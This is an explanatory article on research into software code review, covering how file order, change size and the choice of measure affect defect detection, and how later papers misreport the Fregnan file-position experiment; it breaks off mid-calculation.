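# File order, change size and defect detection in software code review

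## How code changes are reviewed and how detection is measured

In code review, a developer reads a colleague's change to a program before it becomes part of the program. The reviewer looks for defects, asks about anything unclear and decides whether to accept the change. Teams also use review to spread knowledge of the code among their members. In the 1970s companies ran it as a formal procedure with strict rules. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes the modern practice as informal and asynchronous. The author and reviewer need not be at work at the same time, and a software tool passes the change and the comments between them.

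Reviewers overlook many defects. How many depends on the defect and the reviewer, but researchers have also studied the size of the change, in changed lines or files, and the position of each file in the list the reviewer reads. Most of this research concerns people reading code that people wrote. It has a new use now that people also review changes written and submitted by AI coding agents.

### One pull request, from submission to approval

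In an invented example, an online shop wants to give its regular customers a discount. A developer works on a branch, a separate version of the project's code, and changes three files there: one works out each customer's discount, one subtracts the discount from the invoice, and one holds automatic tests. The developer then opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes submitted for review before anyone merges it into the project.

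On GitHub, a widely used site for storing code and working on it together, the reviewer opens the pull request and goes to the "Files changed" tab. This tab shows the diff, a display of the added and deleted lines, grouped by file. According to GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests*, added lines appear in green with a plus sign and deleted lines in red with a minus sign, so an altered line appears twice, once in each colour. The diff also includes a few unchanged lines around each change for context. The reviewer has to expand the file to see the rest of it.

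GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* describes the steps of a review and advises reviewers to take one file at a time. The reviewer clicks beside a line and writes a comment, which stays private until the reviewer submits the whole review. After finishing a file, the reviewer can mark it as "Viewed", which collapses the file and advances a progress bar. At the end, the reviewer writes a summary and picks one of three decisions: "Comment" gives feedback without a verdict, "Approve" accepts the change, and "Request changes" asks the author to fix something first. A request for changes blocks the merge only if the project has set a rule for this.

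If the reviewer of the discount code notices that one group of customers gets no discount, they say so in a comment and request changes. The author corrects the line and adds the new version to the same pull request. GitHub removes the "Viewed" mark from any file that has changed since the reviewer looked at it. The reviewer reads the corrected file again and approves the change, and somebody merges it.

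Gerrit, a review tool that many larger projects host themselves, has much the same process but uses different terms. Gerrit's *Review UI* describes a list of modified files, each with a checkbox for marking it as reviewed, and a voting system in which an approval counts towards acceptance and a veto blocks it. The list also shows how many lines changed in each file. The guide suggests that the files with the most changes are probably the most relevant, and that the total number of changed lines roughly indicates how long the review will take.

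### How file names fix the order

A file's path is its name preceded by the folders that contain it. According to a June 2026 version of GitHub's documentation, the "Files changed" tab lists files in alphabetical order. In the shop example, the paths might be `shop/billing/Invoice.java`, `shop/customers/Discount.java` and `shop/tests/DiscountTest.java`, and the reviewer would see them in that order. The invoice comes first because "billing" begins with a "b", so the reviewer sees the code that uses the discount before the code that calculates it. If the author had named the billing folder "payments", the reviewer would see the calculation first.

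GitHub recently reworked its "Files changed" page. *Improved pull request files changed page on by default* (2026) announced in January that the new version would become the default for all users, who may still switch back. The new page has a file tree, which is a clickable outline of folders and files. *Pull request “Files changed” public preview experience* (2025) describes a change to the order of the tree, which now lists folders before loose files at the same level. GitHub's documentation still gives alphabetical order for the page as a whole. *Pull request “Files changed” public preview and merge experience* (2025) announced an option to have Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, group the changes.

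The sorting code published by Gerrit (2016) always puts the commit message first, where the author explains the change. For a merge, a list of the merged commits comes next. All other files follow in alphabetical order by path, except that a header file goes above the source file of the same name. In languages such as C++, a header file declares what the matching source file contains. Gerrit therefore lists `Cart.h` before `Cart.cpp`, the reverse of alphabetical order.

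Neither default depends on how difficult or risky a file is. Fregnan and colleagues point out that test files tend to come late in the alphabet, so comparing early files with late ones partly means comparing ordinary code with tests. Because a file's position depends only on its name, anyone can move a file by renaming it. Fregnan and colleagues did this in an experiment and found that reviewers were less likely to notice one kind of defect when its file came last.

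### What reviewers look for

A reviewer usually wants to know whether the code does what its author intended, including in unusual cases, whether it could break something elsewhere or open a security hole, and whether the next developer will understand it. Reviewers do much of this checking out of habit. When Fregnan and colleagues asked participants why they had found or missed particular defects, one who had spotted an omission said, "I am accustomed to looking for break statements on every switch expression", having missed such statements in their own code before. Attention also varies within a file. In an eye-tracking experiment that Fregnan and colleagues cite, developers summarising Java code looked longest at method calls.

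Some defects are visible within a few lines. For example, a comment in `Discount.java` might describe a 10% discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, while the line below it checks for a level greater than 2. Customers at level 2 would then get no discount. Finding this defect takes some care because the reviewer has to compare the comment with the condition, but both are on the screen together.

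A delocalised defect is one that a reader can see only by relating code in separate places. Suppose that `Discount.java` gives the discount as a fraction, 0.10, while `Invoice.java` treats it as a percentage and divides it by 100. Customers who should get 10% off then get 0.1% off. Each file looks sensible alone, so the reviewer has to remember which format the other file uses or go back and check. The related code may even be in a file that the author did not change, which the diff leaves out. Long changes make this checking harder. For example, GitHub has an experimental mode for large pull requests in which the browser loads only part of the diff at a time, and GitHub warns that searching the page for a function's name may then not work as expected.

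### Three ways to measure detection

To measure how well reviewers detect defects, a researcher needs to know which defects the code contained. Nobody knows this in ordinary projects, and the three usual methods deal with the problem differently.

One solution is to plant defects in the code deliberately. Experimenters know where these seeded defects are, so they can count both the finds and the misses. Fregnan and colleagues wrote a change of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and hid two defects in it. One was the faulty membership check described above. The other was a missing "break" in code that sets shipping costs by country. Without it, the program continues from the British rate into the rule for all remaining countries and charges twice as much as it should. The participants did not know about the planted defects. The researchers counted a defect as found only if the participant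 had left a remark close to it that clearly described the problem, and a second researcher checked the first one's judgements. Of the 106 participants, 52 found the membership defect and 50 found the missing "break". Together they made 102 of 212 possible finds, or 48%.

The setting that provides this certainty is artificial, because the participants don't know the code and nothing depends on their verdict. The results hold for the kinds of defect that the experimenters chose. Both defects here were visible within a single file, so the experiment offers no direct evidence on delocalised ones. A participant who notices a defect but doesn't report it is counted as having missed it. The method also favours short changes. Fregnan and colleagues used five files partly because they expected a longer task to make people quit. Even so, only 106 of the 372 people who opened the experiment were included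 in the analysis.

Review comments let researchers study real projects on a far larger scale. Sites such as GitHub keep every comment with its file and line, and researchers can use the number of comments on a file as a sign of how much attention it received. Fregnan and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects for this purpose. *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure, the share of changed files that received a comment, as a stand-in for the thoroughness of a review.

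A comment is weak evidence that a reviewer detected a defect, because it may be a question, a remark on style or a compliment. One comment may also stand for several problems. When Fregnan and colleagues read 100 pull requests by hand, they found eight in which a reviewer had commented on one instance of a problem and left the author to fix the others. A missing comment is even harder to interpret. Only 26,685 of the 219,476 pull requests, about one in eight, had any review comment from a person. An uncommented file may be correct, the reviewer may have read it and said nothing, or the reviewer may never have opened it, and the comment record looks the same in all three cases. Fregnan and colleagues could narrow this down in their experiment because the software logged which files were on each participant's screen. The public comment records of GitHub projects contain no such log, and even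 a file on the screen may go unread.

Researchers can also use later repairs to identify defects that a review missed. Suppose a customer complains about a tiny discount three months after the merge, and a developer repairs `Invoice.java`. A researcher finds the repair in the project's history, sees that the earlier pull request changed the same file, and marks that file as having held a defect that the review missed. This mark is called a later-fix label. Later-fix labels are attractive because the defects are real, somebody cared enough to fix them, and the method works for changes of any length.

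The label can be wrong in both directions. A file may be labelled clean only because few people use it and no one has run into its defects yet. A file may be labelled defective because a bug-fixing change touched it for an unrelated reason, or repaired a mistake introduced after the review. Delocalised defects are especially hard to label, because the developer in the example could just as well have repaired `Discount.java`, and the label would then have landed on that file instead. Later fixes also exclude the defects that reviewers caught, since authors correct those before the merge. A count of later fixes therefore includes only some of the defects that reviewers missed, and calculating the share they detected also requires the number they caught.

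### Number found, defect density and detection rate

Even when every defect is known, there are several ways to score a review, and one score can rise while another falls. One measure is the number of defects found. Defect density is the number found per line or per thousand lines reviewed. The detection rate is the share of existing defects that the reviewer found.

Consider two invented reviews of code that is equally faulty, with one defect in every 20 lines.

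| | Short review | Long review |
|---|---|---|
| Lines reviewed | 100 | 1,000 |
| Defects present | 5 | 50 |
| Defects found | 4 | 10 |
| Defect density (found per 1,000 lines) | 40 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |

The long review found 10 defects and the short review found 4, so a manager who rewards reviewers by the number of defects they report would prefer the long one. But the long review missed 40 defects, while the short review missed one.

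In this example density and detection rate fall together, and it is tempting to treat them as the same thing. They are connected by a simple formula:

defects found per 1,000 lines = defects present per 1,000 lines × detection rate

The short review has a density of 50 × 0.8 = 40 defects found per thousand lines, and the long one has 50 × 0.2 = 10. Density follows the detection rate here only because both pieces of code started with 50 defects per thousand lines. If a 100-line change contains a single defect and the reviewer finds it, the density is also 10 per thousand lines, but the detection rate is 100%. A low density can mean that the reviewer missed a lot or that there was little to find. In records from real projects the number of defects present is unknown, so a researcher who uses density to draw conclusions about detection has to assume that small and large changes are about equally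 faulty, or find some way to check.

### Probability and odds

Studies of detection often report results as odds, which are easy to mistake for probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.

Suppose 80 of 100 reviewers find a defect when its file comes first in the list, and 50 of 100 find it when the file comes last. The probabilities of finding it are 0.8 and 0.5. The odds are 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 for the first position and 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 for the last, so the odds ratio for last against first is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. The odds are therefore 75% lower in the last position, while the probability is 30 percentage points lower, a relative drop of 37.5%. Someone who read "75% lower odds" as "75% fewer reviewers" would expect 20 of 100 reviewers to find the defect in the last file, instead of 50.

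Researchers use odds because logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces its estimates in that form. When an event is rare, odds and probability are nearly equal, so confusing them does little harm. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers found each defect about half the time, and at that rate odds and probability differ widely. The odds ratio also depends on the direction of the comparison. In the invented example, comparing first with last gives "four times the odds" and comparing last with first gives "75% lower odds", but both describe the same 80 and 50 reviewers.

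## Change size and the share of defects found

Many teams tell developers to keep pull requests short, often with a limit of 200 to 400 lines per review. The usual reason is that reviewers miss a larger share of the defects in a long change, but few researchers have measured the share found at different change sizes. Most have counted defects found per thousand lines, or comments, and both can fall as changes grow even when reviewers find the same share of the defects.

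### Detection rates in formal inspections

Some early figures come from IBM's formal inspection procedure of the 1970s, which Fagan described in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). The members of a team of about four, including the program's designer and its coder, each studied the material alone. They then met, and one of them, usually the coder, explained every piece of logic while they all looked for errors. A moderator ran the meeting, wrote down the errors and later checked that the author had fixed them.

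Fagan measured an inspection's detection rate, which he called "error detection efficiency", by dividing the number of errors it found by the number in the product beforehand. Nobody can count the errors beforehand, so he added the errors found later to those found by the inspection. In one example, two programmers at the insurance company Aetna wrote a program of 4,439 statements. Inspectors found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, found another 8. Later tests and six months of use revealed no more. The inspectors had therefore found 38 of every 46 known errors, or 82%.

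The figure somewhat overstates how well inspection works. It covers both a design inspection and a code inspection, so it is a poor guide to what a single reading of a diff would catch, and it leaves out errors that nobody had run into after six months. In another project that Fagan mentions, the two inspections together caught about two thirds of the errors reported during development, and each one alone caught a smaller share.

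Fagan's paper addresses size only indirectly, through inspection speed and fatigue, because it did not compare short programs with long ones. For systems software, such as parts of an operating system, Fagan suggested that inspectors prepare at 125 lines of code an hour and then cover 150 lines an hour in the meeting. Most teams became less efficient after two hours and recovered after doing something else, so Fagan advised sessions of at most two hours and no more than two sessions a day.

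### The Cisco study and the 200 to 400 line advice

The figure of 200 to 400 lines comes from a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises it. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to Cisco's teleconferencing software before it went into the shared code, completing 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines. The average was 1,280 lines per review, well above the study's recommended limit, probably because some very large changes raised the average.

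The developers worked in Code Collaborator, a web tool that showed the old and new code side by side and recorded the lines, hours and defects of each review. Smart Bear Software (now SmartBear), which sold the tool, also analysed the data. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, the company's founder Jason Cohen described the project as a study of lightweight review "using our tool", and SmartBear cites the study on a page promoting the product. The company had most to gain from the comparison with older methods, in which its tool was far faster, but advice to review often and in small portions also suits a product that makes each review quick to set up.

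According to AgileConnection, defect density, the number of defects found per line of code, fell dramatically once a review went above 200 lines, so 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. The article reasons that if two reviewers read the same code, the one who finds more defects is more effective, and it divides by the number of lines to extend this comparison to reviews of different code. But short and long changes may contain quite different numbers of defects per line, whereas two reviewers of the same code face the same defects.

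The statistics are in a chapter of Cohen's book rather than in the article. Conley (2009) discusses that chapter and quotes it at length in a blog post, *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. The analysts picked 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions, because the tool's own defect records were not reliable enough. They counted any code change that would not have happened without the review, so a better variable name presumably counted the same as a fix for a crash. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines, but 61% of the reviews found none. That leaves about 117 reviews to show how defect density varies with size, and in those it ranged from 10 to 130 per thousand lines.

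The Cisco study can't give a detection rate because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. People sometimes claim that a reviewer who follows the advice will find 70 to 90% of the defects, but the Cisco data can't support this figure.

The study's analysts also took low defect density in long reviews as a sign that the reviewers had done worse, but in reviews where the author had added explanatory notes beforehand, they took it as a sign that there was little to find. About 15% of the reviews had such notes, and these found hardly any defects. AgileConnection suggests that the authors may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or that the notes may have lulled the reviewers. The analysts read 300 of these reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and asking about other parts of the code, and decided that the authors had already removed the defects. Conley was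 sceptical and suspected that the notes had steered the reviewers.

Fagan ranked parts of a program by density, the number of errors that inspectors found per thousand lines, to identify the most faulty parts. Fagan noted that this ranking holds only if inspectors detect a fairly constant share of the errors. The Cisco analysts instead assumed that the code was about equally faulty and used density to judge the reviewers.

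### How density can fall while the detection rate stays the same

Suppose that a team's changes contain two defects each, plus one more for every 100 lines. Even a very short change has the first two, perhaps because the author misunderstood the request or forgot an unusual case. Suppose also that reviewers always find half of the defects. These figures are averages over many reviews.

| Changed lines | Defects present | Defects found | Detection rate | Found per 1,000 lines |
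|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 50% | 25 |
| 100 | 3 | 1.5 | 50% | 15 |
| 200 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 10 |
| 400 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 6 |

Density drops from 25 to 10 between 50 and 200 lines, and then only from 10 to 6 over the next 800. A manager who saw this as a chart might well conclude that reviewers start to struggle at around 200 lines. In fact they do equally well at every length. Density falls because the two defects that come with every change are spread over more and more lines. With *L* for the number of lines, the density in this example is:

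defects found per 1,000 lines = 1,000 × 0.5 × (2/*L* + 0.01)

The term 2/*L* is large for short changes and almost disappears for long ones, so the curve bends without any threshold.

Real code may behave in a similar way. Koru, Zhang and Mathew studied the modules (separate parts) of large programs and found that defects increase more slowly than module size. The number of defects follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to module size raised to some power. If that power were 0.5, a module four times as long would have twice as many defects, or half as many per line. The researchers concluded that inspectors with limited time should start with the smallest modules. In one commercial system, this would have improved cost-effectiveness by as much as 341% over starting with the largest. They studied whole modules rather than changes to them, so their result makes the pattern in the table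 plausible for pull requests but doesn't prove it.

Chance adds to the effect. One defect found in a 10-line change gives a density of 100 per thousand lines, while one found in a 500-line change gives a density of 2. A review of a very short change can only have a density of zero or a very high one, while a review of a long change can have a density in between. A chart of individual reviews by change size will therefore have tall spikes at the small end, even if size has no effect on how well reviewers find defects. If the analyst leaves out reviews that found nothing, the short ones that remain must all have high densities. In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) advised readers to interpret an earlier study's link between defect density and code size carefully, because size appeared on both sides of the equation.

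The Cisco results give some reason to suspect such an effect. Density is defects found per hour divided by lines read per hour. Cisco's reviewers found around 15 defects an hour, which at 400 lines an hour gives 37.5 defects per thousand lines, close to the average of 32. But according to Conley, the analysts saw no clear relationship between a reviewer's speed and the amount of code, and described defects found per hour as constant whatever the size. If both statements were exactly true, density could not depend on size.

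The fall in density probably comes in large part from the shortest reviews. The chapter allows for more than 15 defects an hour only in reviews of fewer than 175 lines, where a single find affects density most. A real decline in detection is still possible, because reviewers' speeds varied so widely that a modest relationship with size could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Other differences between small and large changes

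Small and large changes also differ in ways that affect defect density, whatever the reviewer does. New code tends to contain more defects than mature code. AgileConnection's rule of thumb is at least 50 defects per thousand lines for new code and perhaps 20 to 30 for mature code, though it warns that the language and type of project can easily make these figures inaccurate. A large change might be mostly new code, or it might move thousands of old lines between folders.

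Generated code has a stronger effect. Suppose a developer fixes the discount rule in the online shop with 40 lines of new code, and the same pull request includes 900 generated lines. The reviewer sensibly skims the generated lines, reads the other 40 closely and finds both of the defects in them. The detection rate is 100%, but the density is about 2 defects per thousand lines, compared with 50 if the analyst counts only the handwritten lines.

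The effect of the author's skill is hard to guess. An experienced developer may take on the large changes and make fewer mistakes in them, which would lower the defect density, but a newcomer may submit a large change because they don't yet know how to divide up the work. Deadlines matter too. Conley mentions several cases at Cisco in which reviewers spent widely different amounts of time on the same code.

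Large changes may also attract more reviewers. Laitenberger and colleagues give the probability that at least one of *k* reviewers finds a defect as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where each reviewer works independently and has a probability *p* of finding it. With *p* at 40%, one reviewer finds 40% of the defects, two find 64% and three find 78%. A company that assigns three reviewers to every large change and one to every small change could therefore catch a larger share of the defects in the large changes, even if each reviewer is less careful with them.

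Reviewers may also know less of the code in a large change, since a change that touches many parts of a program is more likely to include unfamiliar ones. The blog Entropic Thoughts cites figures showing that about 67% of a reviewer's comments were useful by the third time they reviewed the same part of a code base, and that the share reached the project's long-term average by the fourth. So a reviewer might do badly on a large change because some of the code is new to them, in which case they would do just as badly on a small change to that code.

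### The number of defects found at Lucent

One way to avoid the problem with density is to use the number of defects found as the outcome and treat size as a separate influence on it. Laitenberger and colleagues did this with 340 reviews at the German optical networking centre of the telecommunications company Lucent, covering 145 specifications, 94 designs and 101 pieces of code. Usually three people reviewed each item. The code was long by the standards of the Cisco advice, with a median of 1,450 lines excluding comments. The median code review found 14 defects.

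The researchers estimated how the size of the material, the hours reviewers spent preparing and the number of defects they found were related. For code, the standardised coefficient from preparation to defects was 0.56. This means that, for two pieces of code of the same length, reviewers who prepared for one standard deviation longer would find 0.56 standard deviations more defects on average. These figures are on a logarithmic scale because the researchers expected diminishing returns.

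Size had much less influence than preparation. The coefficient from size to preparation was 0.29, so reviewers spent only slightly more time on longer code. The direct coefficient from size to defects was 0.13 and not statistically significant. Adding the indirect influence through preparation gives a total of 0.29, about half the figure for preparation.

If longer code contains more defects and reviewers hardly increase their preparation time, they probably find a smaller share of the defects. This is an inference, because Lucent had no count of the defects present. Defects may also partly determine preparation time, because a reviewer who keeps finding problems has a reason to keep reading. The data provide little evidence about short changes, because not every small change at Lucent was reviewed.

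The average density at Lucent was 7 defects per thousand lines, less than a quarter of Cisco's 32. The difference is very weak evidence about how effective the reviewers were, because the two companies counted lines and defects differently and wrote different software. Laitenberger and colleagues considered Lucent's figure normal for telecommunications and compared it with 9 per thousand lines at Alcatel.

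### How fast reviewers read

The evidence on review rate, the number of lines a person reads per hour, is better. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) used two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs. The programmers were following the Personal Software Process, in which developers keep records of their own work and review it themselves before testing. The study measured the share of defects that a review removed, which is much closer to the detection rate than density is. Review rate still made a significant difference after the analysis controlled for each developer's ability and other differences in how they worked. At the recommended 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code reviews and nearly two thirds in their design reviews.

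These people were reviewing their own programs, and somebody who reads a colleague's pull request knows less about the code but may be more likely to notice its mistakes. Even so, the study supports a connection between speed and the share of defects found, which the Cisco study could not measure. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) based its recommendations on a similar analysis, using data from several hundred code inspections and later testing to relate the effort spent per thousand lines to the effectiveness of the inspection.

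The Cisco study's findings on speed have the same problem as its findings on size. Its reviewers had above-average defect density when they read fewer than 400 lines an hour, and below-average density in 87% of cases when they read more than 450. But the number of lines appears in both the speed and the density, so slow readers will tend to look better even if speed makes no difference. If two reviewers each find five defects in an hour, and one reads 200 lines while the other reads 1,000, the slower reader has a density of 25 per thousand lines and the faster one has a density of 5. Still, AgileConnection makes the convincing point that a reviewer who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour is probably not reading the code at all.

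The right speed also depends on the code. Aetna's inspectors covered its COBOL program at 539 statements an hour in the meeting, faster than the maximum of 500 lines an hour that AgileConnection recommends. They had also prepared individually at 709 statements an hour, which makes the combined rate about 300 statements an hour for each person. These inspections contributed to the 82% detection rate. Fagan reports that inspectors covered such business programs four to six times faster than operating system code.

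### Size counted in files

In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) measured change size in files instead of lines. They asked developers which kinds of review comments were useful, then trained a program to classify comments as useful or not, studying 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. The more files a change contained, the smaller the proportion of comments that were useful to its author.

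This finding is about the proportion of comments that are useful, not the share of defects found. Suppose reviewers make 10 comments on a three-file change, 7 of them useful, and 30 comments on a 20-file change, 15 of them useful. The useful proportion drops from 70% to 50%, but the number of useful comments more than doubles.

In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) used labels based on later fixes instead of comments. They found the lowest risk in pull requests of around ten files and higher risk in very small and very large ones.

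Review times have the same weakness as comments. Gilboy's *Does PR size actually matter?*, written for Sourcery, a company that sells an automated review tool, covers a year of pull requests from 233 open-source projects. Gilboy found almost no correlation between the size of a pull request and how quickly people reviewed it, and suspects that reviewers read the large ones less thoroughly. That may well be true, but the figures don't show how long anyone spent reading. In most of the projects, reviews tended to finish either within four hours or after more than a week, and much of the time in the longer reviews must have been waiting.

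### Splitting a change into parts

If long changes are the problem, splitting them should help. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Effects of Change Decomposition on Code Review*, a controlled experiment with 28 developers, some professionals and some graduate students. Some participants reviewed a whole change, and others reviewed the same change split into parts that each had a single purpose. This comparison is much cleaner than one between small and large changes in a real project, because the code and its defects are the same in both conditions.

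Participants who reviewed the separated change reported fewer false alarms (remarks about problems that don't exist) and looked for context more often. But they did not find more defects, and they understood the reasons for the change no better than the others.

With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Still, the result makes sense if detection depends mostly on how long a reviewer spends on each line, because splitting a change leaves the total number of lines the same. Each reviewer also had all the parts at once, whereas in a real project the author might submit them on different days and the reviewer would come to each one fresh. The experiment therefore tests the effect of separating unrelated work more than the effect of rest between reviews.

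Reducing false alarms is useful because each one takes the author time to investigate, and authors who receive many of them may start to take reviews less seriously. But this experiment does not support splitting changes to catch more defects.

Splitting a change can also hide defects. If the author in the online shop submits `Discount.java` and `Invoice.java` in separate pull requests, possibly to different reviewers, neither reviewer sees that the two files use different formats for the discount. Splitting to meet a line limit might separate the files this way, while splitting by purpose would keep them together.

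### How far a line limit is justified

At most, this evidence shows that reviewers find fewer defects per line in larger changes, and probably a smaller share of the defects when they don't spend proportionally longer reading. The claim about the share depends on the link between speed and detection in Kemerer and Paulk's data, and on the small increase in preparation that Laitenberger and colleagues found for longer code. All of these reviewers were reading code that people had written.

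None of these studies planted known defects in changes of different lengths and compared the shares that reviewers found. An experiment could put the same defects into changes of 100, 400 and 1,600 lines, giving half of the participants the same time for any length and the other half time in proportion to length. If the share found fell with length only in the fixed-time group, longer changes would lower detection by making reviewers hurry. If it fell in both groups, long changes would be harder to review even with plenty of time.

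The limit of 200 to 400 lines is easier to defend as an estimate of how much a person can read carefully in one sitting. Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour gives 300 lines in a two-hour session. In one hour, Kemerer and Paulk's rate gives 200 lines and the Cisco limit gives 400. AgileConnection divides 400 lines by 400 lines an hour to get its recommended maximum of one hour, and adds that performance in any work that needs concentration drops after 60 to 90 minutes.

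On this reading, the limit applies to each session, not to the whole pull request. A reviewer could review a 1,200-line change in four two-hour sessions over two days, at Fagan's speed and within his limits. Many teams would rather not wait that long, which is a good reason to ask for shorter changes. But a team that gives its reviewers two days has little evidence that it must split the change.

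A fixed limit also counts 400 lines of automatic renaming the same as 400 lines of payment logic. The evidence justifies using a limit to prompt authors to ask whether a change has more than one purpose, and to prompt reviewers to take a break. It doesn't justify automatically rejecting a coherent 450-line change, or assuming that a reviewer has read a 150-line change properly because it was short.

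## The controlled experiment on file position

Fregnan and colleagues tested the effect of file position in a controlled experiment. They put one defect in the first of five files and another in the last, then swapped the two files for about half of the participants. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in how often the two groups found a defect was due to either the file's position or chance. None of the studies of change size ran the equivalent experiment, which would plant the same defects in changes of different lengths.

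### How the experiment ran

The researchers wrote the change themselves so that no participant would already know the code. It had five Java files totalling roughly 250 lines, within the 200 to 400 lines that many teams allow. The two defective files were almost equally long, at 46 and 44 lines, and neither referred to the other. The researchers also kept references between non-adjacent files to a minimum, because reviewers who follow them jump around the list, which would have made any effect of position harder to detect.

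Participants worked in an online tool that showed the old and new code side by side, much as Gerrit does. The researchers swapped the positions of the two defective files by renaming them, so both groups saw an ordinary alphabetical list.

The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, LinkedIn and forums such as Reddit, and promised to give five dollars to charity for each valid participant. The invitation didn't mention file position. They first tried the experiment on 15 people in four rounds, adjusting it each time, and left those people out of the results.

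The site randomly assigned participants to one of the two file orders, with instructions to review the change as they normally would. Afterwards it showed them both defects, and they reported whether they had found each one and why. The question about whether file position had made a difference came on a later page so that it couldn't influence the earlier answers. The two groups were similar in experience and in the time they spent on the review.

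### The two defects

One defect was the faulty membership check in the code that sets a customer's discount. In simplified form, it looked like this:

```java
// Level 1: none. Levels 2 to 4: 10%. Level 5 and up: 25%.
if (level > 2 && level < 5) {
    rate = 0.10;
}
if (level >= 5) {
    rate = 0.25;
}
```

The first condition should begin with `level >= 2` to include level 2. Fregnan and colleagues call this a corner-case defect because the code goes wrong only for customers exactly on the boundary. One participant who missed it admitted not reading the comment carefully enough and added that "there was not anything obviously wrong with the code".

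The other defect was the missing `break` in the code for shipping costs:

```java
switch (country) {
    case "Mexico":
        cost = cost * 1.35;
        break;
    case "UK":
        cost = cost * 1.27;
    default:
        cost = cost * 2;
}
```

The British case has no `break`, so the default rule doubles the British price. A reviewer can spot this without knowing anything about shipping, because every other country in the list has a `break`.

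### How many participants found each defect

| Defect | Found when first | Found when last | Odds ratio, first against last | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2.75 | 0.011 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 1.44 | 0.346 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if position had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The difference for the corner-case defect is significant, and would still be if the threshold were halved because the researchers tested two defects. The difference for the missing break is not significant at the 0.05 level.

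Fregnan and colleagues report that reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding the corner-case defect when its file came last rather than first. Among those who saw the file first, 34 found the defect and 22 missed it, so the odds were 34 ÷ 22, or about 1.55. Among those who saw it last, the odds were 18 ÷ 32, or about 0.56, which is 64% lower. The detection rate fell from 61% to 36%, so a reviewer who saw the file last was about 41% less likely to find the defect. After adjusting for experience, interruptions and time spent on the review, the researchers found 62% lower odds.

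With only about 50 people in each group, these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in the corner-case detection rate runs from 6 to 43 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. Significant results from small studies also tend to be too high, because a small study reaches significance mainly when chance has exaggerated the effect.

Each participant had one defect in the first file and one in the last, so the counts also allow a comparison within each person. Of the 106 participants, the 26 who found both defects and the 30 who found neither provide no evidence about position. Among the other 50, 34 found only the defect in the first file and 16 found only the one in the last. If position made no difference and the defects were equally hard, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1.5% of the time. The defects were about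 equally hard, with 52 and 50 finds. Across both defects, participants found 57% of those in first files and 40% of those in last files. This is better evidence for a general position effect than the corner-case result alone, though it suggests a smaller effect.

### How later work retells the result

*Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) misreports the result, saying that developers were "64% less likely" to detect defects in the last file. That would mean only 22% of reviewers found the corner-case defect there, when 36% did. Elsewhere, the paper says reviewers were 64% more likely to find a defect when its file came first instead of last, a claim Rahman and colleagues repeat in *Does Order Matter?*. This happens to be close to the correct figure for the corner-case defect, which is 69%, because 61% of reviewers found it in the first file and 36% in the last. For both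 defects together, the correct figure is 43%. Neither paper mentions that file position had no significant effect on detection of the missing break.

The researchers have also described the result imprecisely. Alberto Bacchelli, one of the experimenters, gave a talk published by Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that presents software research to practitioners. He said that people who saw the corner-case defect first were 175% more likely to find it. This treats the odds ratio of 2.75 as a ratio of probabilities. If it were one, 99% of them would have found the defect (2.75 times 36%). He also reported the missing break, but said that it made no difference whether its file came first or last, although the detection rates were 52% and 43%. In their paper's discussion, Fregnan and colleagues apply the 64% to "a defect" in general.

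Two other papers report the statistics correctly but omit that the result concerned a missing break. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, write that reviewers are less likely to notice bugs in lower files. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) correctly refers to odds, but applies them to bugs of any kind. A reader who knows the experiment only from these summaries would think it had tested defects in general and found the same effect for all of them.

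### Whether only the harder defect depends on position

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position mattered for the corner-case defect because that defect takes more mental effort to find. A reviewer has to understand both the comment and the code, and may have less capacity to do so by the last file. A missing `break` is a familiar pattern that even a tired reviewer can recognise.

It is plausible that file position affects detection of the first defect and not the second, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The effect was significant for the first defect and not for the second, but the two effects don't differ from each other by more than chance would produce.

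The usual way to compare two odds ratios is to take their natural logarithms and subtract. The logarithm of 2.75 is about 1.01 and that of 1.44 is about 0.37, so the difference is 0.64. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from one sample of participants to another, comes from the eight counts in the table. For each defect, the variance of the log odds ratio is the sum of 1 divided by each of its four counts:

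corner case: 1/34 + 1/22 + 1/18 + 1/32 ≈ 0.162

missing break: 1/26 + 1/24 + 1/24 + 1/32 ≈ 0.153

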